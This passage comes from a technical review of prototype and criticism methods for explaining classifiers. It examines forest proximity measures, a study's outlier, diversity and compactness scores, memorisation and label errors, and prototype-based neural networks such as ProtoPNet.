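| German credit | 0.668 | 0.549 / 0.590 | 0.643 / 0.605 | 0.557 / 0.601 | 0.677 / 0.646 |
| 4s and 9s | 0.989 | 0.983 / 0.989 | 0.986 / 0.986 | 0.989 / 0.989 | 0.986 / 0.989 |
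| Funds | not given | 0.330 / 0.380 | 0.557 / 0.557 | 0.557 / 0.557 | 0.555 / 0.555 |

Measuring similarity with the forest clearly helps. A forest proximity does better than straight-line distance in 27 of the table's 30 comparisons, and the three exceptions are all on the digits, where the differences are below 0.003. Some of the advantage may come from units. Units don't affect forests, but straight-line distance gives the most weight to features with large numbers unless they are rescaled first, and the study does not mention rescaling.

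The evidence that GAP is better than the original proximity is much weaker. Yampolsky and colleagues report that GAP gave the best results overall, and with k-medoids its average over the five datasets is higher, at 0.780 against 0.778. But without the German credit dataset, the original proximity would be ahead, by 0.812 to 0.806. GAP has the highest F1 in three of the ten combinations of dataset and selection method.

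The best prototypes scored higher than the forest on diabetes (0.784 against 0.760) and German credit (0.677 against 0.668), matched it on the digits, and scored lower on blood alcohol (0.940 against 0.978). The two leads amount to roughly ten patients out of 393 and nine applicants out of 1,000. Each leading score is also the best of eight attempts. In every attempt, the researchers tuned the number of prototypes for F1, and they don't mention using separate data for this. If they tuned on the test cases, the scores are somewhat inflated. A safer conclusion is that prototypes can roughly match a forest on some datasets, which agrees with what Karolczak and Stefanowski found.

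The study gives the number of prototypes needed only for the digits, where it is two, and for the funds, where a plot shows three. It does not give the number for the German credit result.

Yampolsky and colleagues also value the prototypes because a nearest-prototype classifier takes much less computation to run than a forest. This is true for straight-line distance, but with forest proximities a new case still has to pass through every tree to find which prototype shares its leaves. Computing the proximities is also slow. For the 10,429 funds in their 2023 study, Desai and colleagues needed 5 minutes to train the forest and 20 to extract the similarities.

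### Prototypes against criticisms

The next table gives the prototypes' value first and the criticisms' value second. The first four rows show results for k-medoids. The high-density method gave similar outlier scores and OOD distances. The study does not name the selection method for the funds.

| Dataset | Outlier score | OOD distance | Diversity | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19.5 / 93.9 | 0.24 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 3.94 | 0.72 |
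| Blood alcohol | 14.5 / 123.9 | 0.03 / 0.13 | 1.11 / 3.16 | 0.71 |
| German credit | 64.1 / 316.4 | 0.39 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 4.09 | 0.87 |
| 4s and 9s | 4.8 / 5.4 | 0.07 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 3.53 | 0.33 |
| Funds | 40 / 5,105 | 0.0 / 0.84 | 1.50 / 1.49 | 0.75 |

Criticisms have higher outlier scores and OOD distances than prototypes on every dataset, regardless of how the prototypes were chosen. The outlier scores are about five times as high on diabetes and German credit, more than a hundred times as high on the funds, and only slightly higher on the digits. Yampolsky and colleagues accept that criticisms may be unnecessary for the digits, since one 4 and one 9 are enough to classify nearly every image.

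They conclude from these results that GAP proximity is effective at identifying prototypes and criticisms and telling them apart. The table cannot support a conclusion about GAP in particular, because it has no rows for examples chosen with the original proximity or with straight-line distance. Only the F1 results compare the four measures of likeness.

### Why the criticisms had to look isolated

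Criticisms tend to look isolated even when the prototypes are poor, because the method selects criticisms with low proximity, and low proximity improves both the outlier score and the OOD distance.

The five cases A to E from the earlier example show the effect. Each case in turn is the only prototype, and the case least similar to it is the criticism. E is the criticism in four of the five rounds, and A and C tie when E is the prototype. The average outlier score is 3.0 for the prototypes and 4.3 for the criticisms, even though the prototypes were chosen without regard to suitability.

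Yampolsky and colleagues did not score randomly chosen cases, which would have shown how much of their gap arises in this way. Their study does contain a rough substitute, because they also looked for two other kinds of example, taking every case in turn as the starting point. A semi-factual is the farthest case with the same label as the starting case, and a counterfactual is the nearest case with a different label. Neither search involves prototypes. These are the OOD distances:

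| Dataset | Prototypes | Criticisms | Semi-factuals | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Blood alcohol | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| German credit | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 4s and 9s | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Funds | 0.0 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

If the study used the same distance throughout, the semi-factuals are more isolated than the criticisms on all five datasets, and even the counterfactuals, which are chosen for closeness, are more isolated on three. On the funds, the semi-factuals' outlier score is 4,944, almost the same as the criticisms' 5,105. A rule that picks the farthest case of the same class therefore does about as well on these scores as the witness function. The scores confirm that the criticisms are remote, but they provide no evidence that the witness function finds remote cases better than a simpler rule.

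The low values for the prototypes are more informative, because k-medoids does not require a prototype to have a close neighbour. The prototypes have the lowest OOD distance of the four kinds of example on every dataset, so they do seem to come from crowded parts of the data. Most cases are in crowded regions, though, so a random sample might come from there too, and a random baseline would still be useful.

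### Diversity above its ceiling

Diversity cannot exceed 1 when distance is 1 minus proximity, but the published diversity of the criticisms on the four smaller datasets is between 3.2 and 4.1. Those values could come from straight-line distance, which has no upper limit, but that doesn't explain the diversity of 1.50 for the funds' prototypes, because that score is labeled GAP.

Dividing by the wrong number would explain the published value of 1.5. Three prototypes make three pairs, and if each pair is at distance 1, the distances add up to 3. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the correct average of 1, while dividing by the number of prototypes minus one gives 1.5. For two prototypes both divisors are 1, and the published value for the two prototypes of digits is 1.00. In general, this error would multiply the true average by half the number of examples.

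This is a guess, but if it is right, it would change the meaning of the whole column. The diabetes prototypes score 0.99 and the criticisms 3.94. With two prototypes and ten criticisms, the true averages would be 0.99 and 0.79, so the prototypes would be more diverse. The study does not give the number of criticisms, so readers cannot tell from the published values which group is more diverse.

Yampolsky and colleagues conclude that prototypes score lower than criticisms on diversity, and they read this as consistency among prototypes. The funds also break this pattern, with 1.50 for the prototypes and 1.49 for the criticisms. The difference is trivial, and both values are probably near the maximum for three examples. Each of the three prototypes comes from a different category, and cases from different categories rarely share a leaf.

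### Compactness without a comparison

Yampolsky and colleagues describe the compactness values as "on a very small scale" and take them as proof that the prototypes represent their cases excellently. But the values for the four smaller datasets range from 0.33 to 0.87. If they are distances calculated as 1 minus proximity, the largest possible value is 1, and the average case in German credit would have a proximity of only 0.13 to its own prototype.

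The study also says that a comparison with the criticisms confirms the result, but it reports no compactness for criticisms. The useful comparison would be with randomly chosen prototypes, or with the lowest compactness possible for the same number of prototypes. Without either, we can't tell whether a compactness of 0.72 on the diabetes dataset is good or bad.

The high-density method has worse compactness than k-medoids on diabetes, blood alcohol and the digits, which is expected because k-medoids minimises this quantity. On German credit it has better compactness (0.83 against 0.87), but also much higher diversity (2.43 against 0.99). If the wrong-divisor guess is right, those diversity values mean it used about five prototypes and k-medoids about two. Extra prototypes always improve compactness, so the high-density method may score better there only because it has more of them.

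### Outlier scores below their floor

The printed formula cannot give an outlier score below the class size, because the GAP proximities from one case add up to 1. In each round of the diabetes experiment, the forest trains on about 314 rows, or 157 per class on average. The published outlier scores are both lower than that, at 19 for the prototypes and 94 for the criticisms.

The digits have about 144 training images per class and score 4.8 and 5.4. The funds have about 1,067 training examples per category, and their prototypes score 40. Only the funds' criticisms, at 5,105, score clearly above the floor. Yampolsky and colleagues do not describe any step that would lower the scores, so the explanation has to be inferred from the numbers.

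Counting each case's proximity to itself as 1 is not enough, because it only halves the floor. It would also limit every score to the class size, but the score of 5,105 is larger than the number of funds in the whole dataset.

The usual rescaling by the class median and deviation would not give prototypes scores of 19 or 64 either, because it puts an ordinary case near 0 and a very typical one below 0. Even MathWorks' version, which drops the minus sign, would not give them scores that high.

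The results section describes the score as a "proportion of in-class samples" relative to the sum of squared proximities, which suggests another possibility. The researchers may have divided the class's share of the data (0.5 for two equal classes), instead of its size, by that sum. If so, every published outlier score would be possible with GAP proximities.

The other scores rule out unscaled GAP proximities, however. A training image can get GAP proximity to a prototype only from the roughly 63 per cent of trees whose samples include that prototype. With one prototype per class, compactness on the digits therefore could not be much below 0.37, even if the prototype were alone in every leaf. In practice the prototype shares its leaves with many other images, so compactness should be close to 1, but the published value is 0.33.

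A common scale fits the outlier scores and compactness fairly well. If a prototype has the same proximity *p* to every member of its class, its outlier score is 1/*p*² and its compactness is 1 − *p*. The table compares the score this implies with the published one.

| Dataset | Compactness | Implied proximity | Implied outlier score | Published outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.28 | 13 | 19 |
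| Blood alcohol | 0.71 | 0.29 | 12 | 14 |
| German credit | 0.87 | 0.13 | 59 | 64 |
| 4s and 9s | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 5 |
| Funds | 0.75 | 0.25 | 16 | 40 |

The calculation is crude, but the published scores are all within a factor of three of the implied ones, whereas unscaled GAP proximities would give scores in the hundreds or thousands. Proximities that fit the published scores are normal for the original measure, which is the share of trees in which two cases end in the same leaf. They could also be GAP proximities rescaled to fill the range from 0 to 1, for example by dividing them all by the largest.

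Some researchers adjust GAP proximities. In *Random Forest Autoencoders for Guided Representation Learning*, Aumon, Ni and colleagues (2025) give each case a new proximity to itself, average the proximities in the two directions between each pair of cases, and rescale each case's proximities to add up to 1. These steps would leave the floor in place, so they cannot be what happened here.

Which results still hold depends on which explanation is right. If all the proximities were stretched by one factor, every outlier score would change in the same proportion, and the criticisms on diabetes would still score about five times as high as the prototypes. If the scores came from the original proximity instead, the criticisms would still be more isolated than the prototypes, but the results would not describe the geometry that GAP was designed to capture. In both cases, the sizes of the scores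 mean little across datasets, because they depend on the scaling and on how large the forest's leaves are, so the 5,105 for the funds does not show that their criticisms are more than fifty times as unusual as those in the diabetes data.

### The funds

The funds' prototypes have a strange OOD distance of 0.0. Comparing each example with itself cannot explain this, because the criticisms would then score 0 too. On the shared-leaf scale, a distance of 0 means that for each prototype, another example lands in the same leaf in every tree.

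The twins may be share classes, which are versions of one fund that hold the same portfolio but charge different fees. Desai and colleagues kept only the oldest share class of each fund and had 1,167 funds in the same three categories, compared with 4,002 in the 2024 study. If the larger number includes several share classes of many funds, copies of one portfolio could also appear in both the training and test data, which would inflate the F1 score.

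Even so, the F1 score is only about 0.56. In the 2023 study, a forest reached 0.96 on 119 categories, but it used 373 features instead of sixteen. Yampolsky and colleagues give the forest's own F1 for the other four datasets but not for this one, so the low score may be due to the three prototypes or to a weak forest.

Yampolsky and colleagues rely instead on a two-dimensional map of the funds, which shows three clear clusters with a prototype at the centre of each. They drew the map from the original proximity, which exaggerates how well a forest separates the classes. When Rhodes and colleagues used it to draw a similar map of sonar signals, a straight line could almost separate the two classes, although the forest misclassified about 16 per cent of the signals. The clear clusters in the funds map are therefore weak evidence that the prototypes represent their categories well.

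The map also gives the study's best example of why criticisms are useful. Some Large Growth funds lie closer to the other two categories than to their own cluster, and the criticism is one of them. A user who saw only the three prototypes would not know that this group exists. The study does not report what these funds hold, so it is unclear whether they follow an unusual strategy or are in the wrong category.

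There is some independent evidence that a fund's isolation is meaningful, because its outlier score predicted how closely it would follow its benchmark. Desai and colleagues sorted the funds in each of the three categories into quarters by outlier score, using the original proximity. They then measured how much of the variation in each fund's returns over the next three years was explained by its category's benchmark. Among Large Blend funds, the S&P 500 explained 99 per cent of the variation for the median fund in the most typical quarter and 89 per cent in the most isolated quarter. The other two categories showed a similar pattern. These results don't show how much money the funds made.

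## Are atypical cases the ones the classifier gets wrong?

Yampolsky and colleagues showed that their criticisms were isolated, but they did not publish how often the forest misclassified them. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the model handles these cases badly, because a classifier can get atypical cases right and typical ones wrong.

### Four combinations

Most cases are typical, and the classifier gets them right. *SAMOSA* points out that the "ship" class in CIFAR-10 contains many ferries and few kayaks. A classifier trained on that class should therefore have little trouble with another ferry.

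A classifier can get a typical case wrong because it relies on a shortcut. If it has learned that blue water means "ship", it will misclassify an ordinary photograph of a duck on a lake. A cluster of mislabelled training cases can also cause errors on typical cases. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), researchers gave some training images the wrong label and traced which images had pushed the classifier towards a particular error. For one misread handwritten 9, the ten most harmful training images all came from the mislabelled group. For a chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, when two would be expected by chance.

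A classifier can get atypical cases right. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a distance test flagged about 1 per cent of the reference radar images as outliers. It flagged between 45 and 94 per cent of a second set of 1,345 images, depending on the network and the settings, yet the networks classified that set very well on average. A classifier may also correctly label an atypical photograph, such as one of a kayak in the ship class, only because that photograph was in its training data.

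A case can also be both atypical and misclassified. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), a network classified an oddly drawn 5 as a 0. The nearest 0s in the data looked nothing like it, and its closest neighbours in the network's internal features were 5s.

The witness function separates typical cases from atypical ones but doesn't take the classifier's errors into account. Even with forest proximities, which come from the classifier, the atypical cases need not be the misclassified ones. In the earlier example with three trees and five applicants, the criticism was Ann, and the forest's out-of-bag vote on her is correct. The forest's only error among the five is Dev, the prototype of the approved applicants. He is out of bag only in tree 3, where the one in-bag applicant in his leaf is Cara, whom the bank refused, so the forest predicts refusal for him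 too.

GAP proximities contain the information needed to find Dev's error, because all his proximity goes to an applicant from the other class. The witness function loses this information because it averages over all cases regardless of class.

### Ranking cases by the model's behaviour

In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) ranked images using five measures of how a neural network, or a group of networks, responds to them, rather than using similarities.

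| Measure | Calculation | Sign of an outlier | Uses the correct label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | Smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class | Small change | No |
| Change after retraining | Difference in the prediction after further training on data without the image | Large difference | No |
| Agreement | Differences between the predictions of many networks trained on different subsets | Large differences | No |
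| Confidence | Average probability that these networks give to their top class | Low probability | No |
| Privacy | Strongest privacy protection under which networks still classify the image correctly | Only weak protection works | Yes |

The privacy measure relies on differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training case and adds noise, so that it is hard to tell from the finished model whether a particular case was in the data. The model still learns patterns that many cases share, but it tends to lose the details of rare cases.

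Only the privacy measure depends on whether the prediction is correct. The other four can rank an image as well represented even if the network is confidently and stably wrong about it.

Carlini and colleagues calculated all five measures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found them strongly correlated. Agreement and confidence correlated most closely, as expected, since both are calculated from similar groups of networks. On the three smaller datasets, distance to the boundary correlated closely with change after retraining, but on ImageNet it correlated more closely with agreement and confidence.

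They then asked 400 people to judge more than 100,000 images. Each person saw nine random images from one class at a time and picked either the best or the worst. The choices correlated with all five measures. For example, 25 per cent of the choices for the worst MNIST digit fell in the tenth of images closest to the boundary, where random choices would give 10 per cent. People agreed much more about bad examples than about good ones. When 50 people saw identical grids, agreement was 80 per cent on the worst image and 27 per cent on the best, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

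The form that people filled in limits what the study can show about atypical cases. People were asked to pick an image that did not show the named class if there was one, and otherwise the image that was hardest to recognise. A mislabelled image therefore took priority over an unusual one, so the "worst" images include both label errors and atypical cases.

### Where the measures disagree

The disagreements were rarer but more informative. Carlini and colleagues looked for images that the group of networks classified confidently and consistently but ranked in the bottom half on privacy, distance to the boundary and change after retraining. They called these "memorized exceptions". The exceptions in the "shirt" class of Fashion-MNIST included a shirt that looks like a dress, others that look like shorts, and several that could pass for T-shirts. The networks classify these training images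 correctly, but only by memorising them.

Other images ranked low on privacy but high on the remaining measures. These "uncommon submodes" are small groups of similar cases, such as the 1s written with serifs in MNIST, all of which fell into this category. They come closest to criticisms in Kim and colleagues' sense, since a few prototypes would easily fail to represent them. The ordinary networks still classify them well. Images that ranked high on every measure were "canonical prototypes".

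Memorized exceptions are not necessarily label errors, because they are defined by rankings and nobody relabelled the images. Carlini and colleagues say the group probably includes mislabelled, misleading and inherently ambiguous images. Memorized exceptions made up about 10 per cent of the 5,000 most atypical images.

### Training on typical or atypical cases only

If atypical cases were mostly mistakes, a network trained only on them should do badly. Carlini and colleagues ranked the training images by distance to the decision boundary and trained networks on slices of 5,000. On MNIST, the most atypical slice gave the best result, nearly 99 per cent accuracy on test images. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best slice came from the middle of the ranking. For CIFAR-10, that slice started at the 60th percentile and gave 77 per cent accuracy.

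With small training sets, training on the most typical images gave better results on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Above roughly 10,000 images on Fashion-MNIST and 20,000 on CIFAR-10, training on the most atypical images did better. So most of the atypical images in these datasets are useful for training, but a network needs enough data to benefit from them.

Networks trained only on typical images made almost all their additional errors on atypical test images. This is the study's most direct evidence that atypical cases are harder, but those networks had seen no atypical cases in training. The measure of typicality also makes this result more likely, because a small change in the network can push an image close to the boundary into the wrong class.

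On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on typical images were also about twice as robust to adversarial changes as networks trained on outliers. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) similarly reports that on CIFAR-10, as the share of hard images in the training data rises, accuracy improves on normal test images but falls on adversarially altered ones.

### Cases that a network gets right only by memorising them

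Whether a network gets an atypical case right often depends on whether the case was in its training data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turned this into a score for each training case *i*:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

If 95 per cent of networks trained with a kayak image call it a ship, but only 20 per cent of those trained without it do, its score is the difference, 0.75. Removing one case at a time would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70 per cent of the cases. For each case, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

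About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Those with scores near 1 were a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing the 32 per cent lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images that depended heavily on memorised training images of the same class, and 1,298 of these depended on just one training image. On CIFAR-100, removing such training images cut accuracy on the test images that depended on them from 72 to 45 per cent.

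Rare cases can be worth memorising. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a network was trained to avoid memorisation on a version of ImageNet with some very small classes, and it failed to learn those with fewer than 80 training images.

Networks also memorise wrong labels. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), between 20 and 80 per cent of the training labels were wrong. After five passes through the data, the networks still predicted the correct label for 83 to 96 per cent of the mislabelled cases. After 200 passes, they reproduced the wrong label for 96 to 98 per cent of them. A training error near zero therefore does not show whether atypical cases are hard or whether their labels are right.

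In a side experiment, Feldman and Zhang kept the internal features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. Just 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The memorised images already lay close to the rest of their class in the trained features. If a method chooses criticisms using the features of the classifier it is explaining, unusual images that the classifier memorised may therefore look typical. Using features from a network that did not train on those images would avoid this.

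### Telling rare cases from wrong labels

A memorisation score cannot separate a rare but correctly labelled case from a mislabelled one, because a network must memorise both. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses training-dynamics maps instead, which are based on the probability that a language model gives to each case's label after each pass through the training data. The mean of these probabilities is called confidence, and their standard deviation is called variability. Easy cases have high confidence and low variability, ambiguous cases have high variability, and hard-to-learn cases have low confidence and low variability.

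To test whether hard-to-learn cases are mislabelled, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1 per cent of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the model must work out who or what a blank refers to. The flipped cases moved to low confidence, and a simple detector trained on confidence alone could pick them out. They then ran the detector on the original labels and re-annotated a sample without seeing the labels or the detector's output. In WinoGrande, 67 per cent of the flagged cases were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13 per cent of the unflagged ones. The 67 per cent is rough because the detector flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 cases. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the shares were 76 and 4 per cent.

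*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two photographs of harmless moles, one correctly labelled but hard to classify and the other mislabelled as melanoma. The network's predictions mostly disagreed with the given label throughout training for mislabelled images, but switched between agreeing and disagreeing for hard, correctly labelled ones. This difference helped tell them apart, while the network's uncertainty alone did not separate the two photographs.

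Detectors of label errors can also mistake rare cases for mislabeled ones. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that these detectors tended to treat cases from small classes as suspect. Calibrating the model first, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right, removed this tendency.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images, which people have relabelled since the original release. All 66 misclassified the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images. Of those with a clear new annotation, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent of all the images. Another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11 per cent were correctly labelled images of a single object.

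Other datasets gave similar results. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images collected in the same way, 67 per cent of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabelled. On CIFAR-10, a group of strong classifiers all misclassified a few of the same images, and about half of those were mislabelled. Mislabelled images make up a smaller share of a single classifier's errors. Guo found that a ResNet-50 misclassified a quarter of the ImageNet images, and 28 per cent of those were mislabelled.

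People also accept many of the classifier's predictions that are scored as errors. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, five people judged each image that a ResNet-101 had misclassified. The error rate fell from 22.7 to 9.5 per cent when a prediction was counted as right if at least four of them accepted it.

These figures give the share of errors that are label mistakes, not the share of atypical cases that are errors, and neither share can be calculated from the other alone.

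### Atypical of what?

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, come closer to measuring the link between typicality and errors. To detect an image classifier's confident mistakes, they measured each image's distance to training images in the network's internal features. Distance from the whole training set tracked errors under artificial distortions such as noise, but could mislead under natural changes such as unusual photographs. Distance from the correctly classified training images of the predicted class tracked errors under those natural changes too. Classes whose images varied more in these features also had higher failure rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64 across networks.

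This gives a reason to prefer criticisms that are atypical of their predicted class when the aim is to find errors. But typicality can add little to the network's own confidence. Shin and Kim combined the distance with that confidence and measured how often a correct prediction ranked above an error. For two versions of one network, the combination improved on confidence alone by 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points. Typicality helps most when the network's confidence is a poor predictor of whether it is right.

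*SAMOSA* applies typicality to active learning, in which a program chooses the unlabelled cases that people should label next. A common approach picks the cases the network classifies with the least confidence. According to *SAMOSA*, this misses atypical cases such as white tigers, because networks often misclassify them with high confidence. Its method trains one network in the ordinary way and another with a technique that makes it more robust. People then label the cases on which the two networks' outputs differ most.

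The cases chosen in *SAMOSA* lay near the boundaries between classes, and labelling them raised accuracy by up to 3 per cent over the best competing methods. They also included more confident errors than cases chosen by uncertainty, especially in the early rounds. *SAMOSA* calls them "atypical criticisms" after Kim and colleagues, but it finds them through disagreement between classifiers, so its results don't show that cases with high witness values are misclassified more often.

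### The check for a given model

One can test whether a particular model makes more errors on atypical cases by comparing the error rate on its criticisms with the error rate on random cases of the same class. The classes need to match because criticisms that are mostly shirts, which are easily confused with T-shirts, will have a high error rate even if they are no harder than other shirts.

The predictions must come from a model that did not train on the case, since a network can get almost any training case right by memorising it. A random forest provides such predictions through its out-of-bag votes, without extra training. For other classifiers, a five-part split like the one Yampolsky and colleagues used also works. They had both kinds of prediction, so they could have run the comparison on all five of their datasets.

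*Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2022) found that a classifier did better on the test images with the lowest difficulty scores. Those scores come from the classifier's own training, so a link with its errors is less surprising than it would be for a witness function.

The usual handful of criticisms is too few to test whether the classifier gets them wrong more often than other cases. Suppose it gets 5 per cent of random cases wrong and 20 per cent of criticisms. Ten random cases would include three or more errors only about 1 per cent of the time, so three errors among ten criticisms would be good evidence of a difference. But ten criticisms would include three or more errors only about a third of the time. With 100 criticisms, we would expect 20 errors, against 5 in 100 random cases, and that difference is easy to detect. A researcher can get 100 criticisms by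 going further down the ranking of witness values, though the later ones will be less atypical.

Someone should then review the errors in both groups without seeing the recorded labels. Guo's results suggest that in many of these cases the recorded label is wrong, and showing such a case to a loan officer as a weakness of the classifier would be misleading.

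## Neural networks: other prototypes, other scores

Most of the prototypes so far are training cases that a method picks by comparing cases with one another. With neural networks, researchers can also group a trained network's decisions by the features behind them, or build a network that classifies each case by comparing it with prototypes it has learned. Either way, the prototype is usually a list of numbers inside the network, and people see the training image nearest to it. Researchers have also devised their own scores for these prototypes, some of which share a name with one of the four scores but measure something else.

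### Grouping decisions by the features behind them

When a network classifies a photograph, its internal units respond with different strengths. One unit might respond to feathers and another to water. These responses, called activations, show which features the network detected but not which ones it used to classify the photograph. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, therefore use relevances. A unit's relevance is its share of the score for the predicted class. They compute it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes that score back through the network one layer at a time.

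To find the prototypes of a class, they run its training images through the network and record the relevance of every unit in one layer. Images that the network classifies for similar reasons then lie close together. They fit a Gaussian mixture to these points, which describes them as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Here ν is an image's list of relevances, and each cluster *i* has a centre μ, a spread Σ and a share λ of the images. Each centre is a prototype, meaning a typical way of deciding, such as calling an image a flamingo because of feathers, red colour and water. The centre is an average that may match no real image, so Dreyer and colleagues display the training image closest to it.

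For a new image, the logarithm of *p* measures how typical the decision is, and a low value marks an outlier. Subtracting the nearest centre from the image's relevances shows what is unusual about the decision. For one flamingo, the network relied more on water and less on red than it did for the prototype. The witness function gives only one number for how badly the prototypes represent a case, so it would not show a user what is unusual about the flamingo.

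Estimating the clusters takes a lot of data. VGG-16, one of the three networks in the study, has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. A full covariance matrix for one cluster would have more than 131,000 distinct entries, while an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues list unstable estimates from small samples as a limitation. As with k-medoids, the user must also choose the number of prototypes.

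### Five tests

Dreyer and colleagues compared prototypes built from relevances with prototypes built from activations on ImageNet classes. Each cell gives three figures, for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 in that order. Higher is better throughout. The activation column uses each unit's largest response.

| Test | What it measures | Relevances | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How far the class score falls when the prototype's most important units are switched off in turn | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 |
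| Stability | How similar the prototypes are when computed from different subsets of the data | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 |
| Sparseness | How far a prototype is from weighting all units equally | 37.1, 36.6, 37.0 | 7.1, 4.9, 9.8 |
| Coverage | How often a new image matches the right prototype among those of eight related classes | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | How well the likelihood separates images of a class from images of related classes | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |

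Relevances did better than activations on four of the five tests with every network. The advantage was small for faithfulness and large for coverage, where guessing among eight classes would score 12.5. Activations were barely useful for outlier detection, where guessing would score 50.

Activations scored highest on stability, probably because their prototypes weight all units almost equally, and such prototypes resemble each other whatever images they come from. A high stability score therefore means little unless the prototypes are also sparse.

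Using more prototypes per class made them less stable but sparser, and improved coverage and outlier detection. Faithfulness hardly changed. More prototypes worked better for the first few units Dreyer and colleagues switched off, as they say one might expect, since the nearest prototype should then match an image more closely. Later in the process, a few broad prototypes worked better.

The outliers in the fifth test are images of other classes, such as a different kind of cat, so the result does not show whether the method finds criticisms.

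### Typical decisions can be bad ones

ImageNet's "carton" class shows why it is not enough to look at outliers. When Dreyer and colleagues examined the class's prototype, they found that its most characteristic feature was a grey Chinese watermark covering the whole image. A photograph of a carton with this watermark would count as ordinary, even though the network relies on a feature unrelated to cartons.

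They also looked at the training images farthest from the carton prototype and found a group of cats sitting in cartons. The network had learned to treat cat features as evidence for "carton". When they increased the number of prototypes, this group got its own prototype.

Some prototypes revealed wrong labels. One prototype for "tiger cat" showed tigers, and one for "passenger car", a type of railway carriage, showed buses. Mislabelled cases like these form clusters, so a method that looks for isolated cases would probably miss them.

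The likelihood can also flag images from unrelated datasets. Dreyer and colleagues measured how well it separated birds from other images in networks trained on bird photographs, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It averaged 98.0, compared with 92.0 for a detector based on the network's highest class probability. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a detector called Energy did slightly better than the likelihood. In one failure, a blurry image from a dataset of scenes passed as an ordinary "Windsor tie" because many training images of ties are low-resolution and the network had learned to associate blur with ties.

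### Networks that classify by prototypes

In ProtoPNet, the best-known network with built-in prototypes, a prototype represents part of an image. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes how it works. The network converts an image into a grid of feature vectors and finds the one closest to each prototype. It then turns the squared distance *d*² into a similarity,

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

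where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is close to 0 for a distant prototype and large for a near one. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these similarities.

Training pulls the images of a class towards that class's prototypes and away from the others. The algorithm then moves each prototype onto the nearest feature vector from a training image of its class, so that each prototype corresponds to a real image patch that people can look at. Some prototypes end up representing background, and the ProtoPNet paper suggested removing these after training.

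Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, found a less visible problem, which is that some prototypes are not the most similar prototype for any training image. They call these prototypes "ghosted". They trained versions of ProtoPNet and two other designs, ProtoVAE and FLINT, whose prototypes represent whole images, and counted the ghosted prototypes. The table gives their share for two of the designs.

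| Dataset | ProtoPNet (%) | ProtoVAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 61.0 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 58.0 | 1.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 49.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 0 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 22.1 | 64.2 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 15.6 | 56.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 69.5 | 33.5 |

ProtoPNet had 50 prototypes for the MNIST digits, so about 30 of them were ghosted. Someone who studied all 50 to learn how the network classifies digits would spend most of their time on prototypes that are not the best match for any training image.

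ProtoPNet's class score is a weighted sum over all the prototypes, so a ghosted prototype, one that is never the most similar, can still add to the score. Gautam and colleagues' conclusion that the networks never use ghosted prototypes for prediction is therefore too strong for ProtoPNet. It would hold for a classifier that uses only the nearest prototype.

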